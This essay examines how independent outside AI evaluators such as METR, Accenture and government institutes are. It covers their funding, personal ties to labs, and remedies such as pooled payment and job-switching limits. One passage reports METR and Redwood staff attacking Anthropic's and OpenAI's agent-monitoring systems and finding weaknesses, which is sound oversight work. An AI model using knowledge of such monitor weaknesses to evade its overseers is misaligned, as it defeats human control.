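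Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If one of them completed ten reviews and Anthropic withheld the worst two, readers would see eight reassuring reports and wouldn't know that the others existed. Anthropic could largely fix this by publishing the number of reviews it commissions in each tier.

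The commentator SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, no real authority and too many ties to the company.

The complaint that embedded evaluators lack authority is hard to dispute. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But a bank inspector has a legal right to be there, and her agency can punish the bank. METR's staff are there with Anthropic's permission, which it could withdraw. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but much less than a legal right would.

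METR's size is also a limit. Its website listed 27 technical staff in November, and it would need 36 to place six people in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord.

### METR's money and personal ties

METR says that it relies on donations, has never accepted money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Developers do give it many free tokens, which it uses for evaluations and its other research. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also earns a small amount from a contract with the EU's AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

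In September the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that some of METR's money depends on Anthropic's success. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises the claim without checking it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Bass says the stake helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations linked to the couple, and that these organisations support METR.

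Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that his organisation hadn't received the shares. METR's published list of supporters names neither organisation, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds with many donors. The claim is therefore unproven. METR could help settle it by publishing the size of each large donation and asking the pooled funds where their money came from.

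If Bass is right, the conflict of interest would be large whether or not anyone acted on it. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion in May. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion, and a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the foundation more than ten times what METR raised. A donor in that position would have a reason to dislike a damaging report, but there is no evidence that any donor has tried to influence one.

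The personal ties are better documented, partly because METR disclosed them. SE Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving.

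SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Such a rule seems fair for individual staff with these ties, who could stay off the assessments concerned. It is a less convincing reason to exclude the whole organisation, because few people understand these models and many of them have worked at a laboratory.

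METR has published criticism of companies that give it access. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These reports show that METR isn't simply a mouthpiece for the companies. However, a company can admit to flaws in its monitoring and fix them with little harm to its business. METR would face a harder test of its independence if it concluded that a company shouldn't release a model the company was about to sell.

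An evaluator with deep access also becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have good reason to demand strong security from evaluators, but such demands favour large consultancies over small nonprofits.

### Who pays the other evaluators

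Anthropic announced in September that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators to attack Anthropic's newest models and test its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers.

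Anthropic's rule is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Accenture probably isn't financially dependent on Anthropic, because $200 million a year is small next to its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But it has built part of its business around Claude, so a damning report could hurt both companies. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither was available yet. There were also no common standards for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report.

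Evaluators funded by charity avoid direct payment from the company they check, but they may still have a financial interest in its success. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also gave $22.7 million in October to Epoch AI, whose compute estimates appear throughout these debates (Epoch AI, *Funders*). Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that far more funding, as much as $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. If the next generation of donors made its fortune from AI shares, many evaluators' budgets will depend on the value of the companies they check.

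### Government testers

Taxpayers could fund evaluations instead. UK AISI and CAISI already test models, and neither depends on an AI company for its budget. A government body can also handle secrets that a company wouldn't show to a nonprofit.

Industry also influences publicly funded evaluators. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that companies set, or helped to set, many of the safety testing standards at the British and American institutes. One of these companies, Scale AI, announced a partnership with the American institute in February 2025. Four months later, Meta bought almost half of Scale. Governments have their own interests too, because they buy AI systems and want their national companies to win. An agency can also lose its budget or director after an election.

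Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government so that officials rely less on what companies tell them. This is probably the most useful remedy for the kind of influence their interviewees mentioned most often, in which companies shape what officials think the problem is. It is also slow and expensive, since AI laboratories pay far more than governments do.

### Private regulators that compete

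In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a compromise called regulatory markets. A government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy services from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could revoke their licences. Amodei's proposal to let licensed third parties test models borrows part of this idea.

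If developers can choose their regulator, they might choose the most lenient one. Suppose a failed test costs a developer $500 million in delays, and a strict regulator fails 30% of models while a lenient one fails 10%. The expected cost of delays is $150 million with the strict regulator and $50 million with the lenient one, so the developer would pay up to $100 million more for the lenient regulator.

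The threat of losing a licence has to outweigh that. If a licence is worth $200 million in future profits and inspectors catch half of the lenient regulators, the expected loss is $100 million, which is barely enough. If they catch one in ten, it falls to $20 million. Catching them is difficult when the aim is to prevent rare disasters, because a lenient regulator and a strict one may both go for years without an accident. The government would have to retest a sample of models itself, and it would need much of the expertise the private regulators were supposed to supply.

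### Pooled money and limits on changing jobs

An experiment in India suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied industrial plants in Gujarat that hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

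AI safety is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so rechecking would be less reliable. The experiment also changed several things at once, and the change in payment may have mattered less than the random assignment and the rechecks. In an AI pool, developers should therefore neither choose nor pay their evaluators. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, random assignment would sometimes pick one with a conflict of interest, so the pool would need to let evaluators withdraw.

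Limiting moves between companies and evaluators would address the personal ties. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top financial officers has just come from the audit team. A similar rule for AI could stop evaluators from assessing a former employer, or from joining a company soon after assessing it. The second restriction matters more, because an evaluator who hopes for a job has a reason to be lenient. But it would also make evaluation a less attractive career, and METR and its peers already compete for staff with laboratories that can pay much more. A waiting period would be easier to accept if the pool paid evaluators' salaries while they waited.
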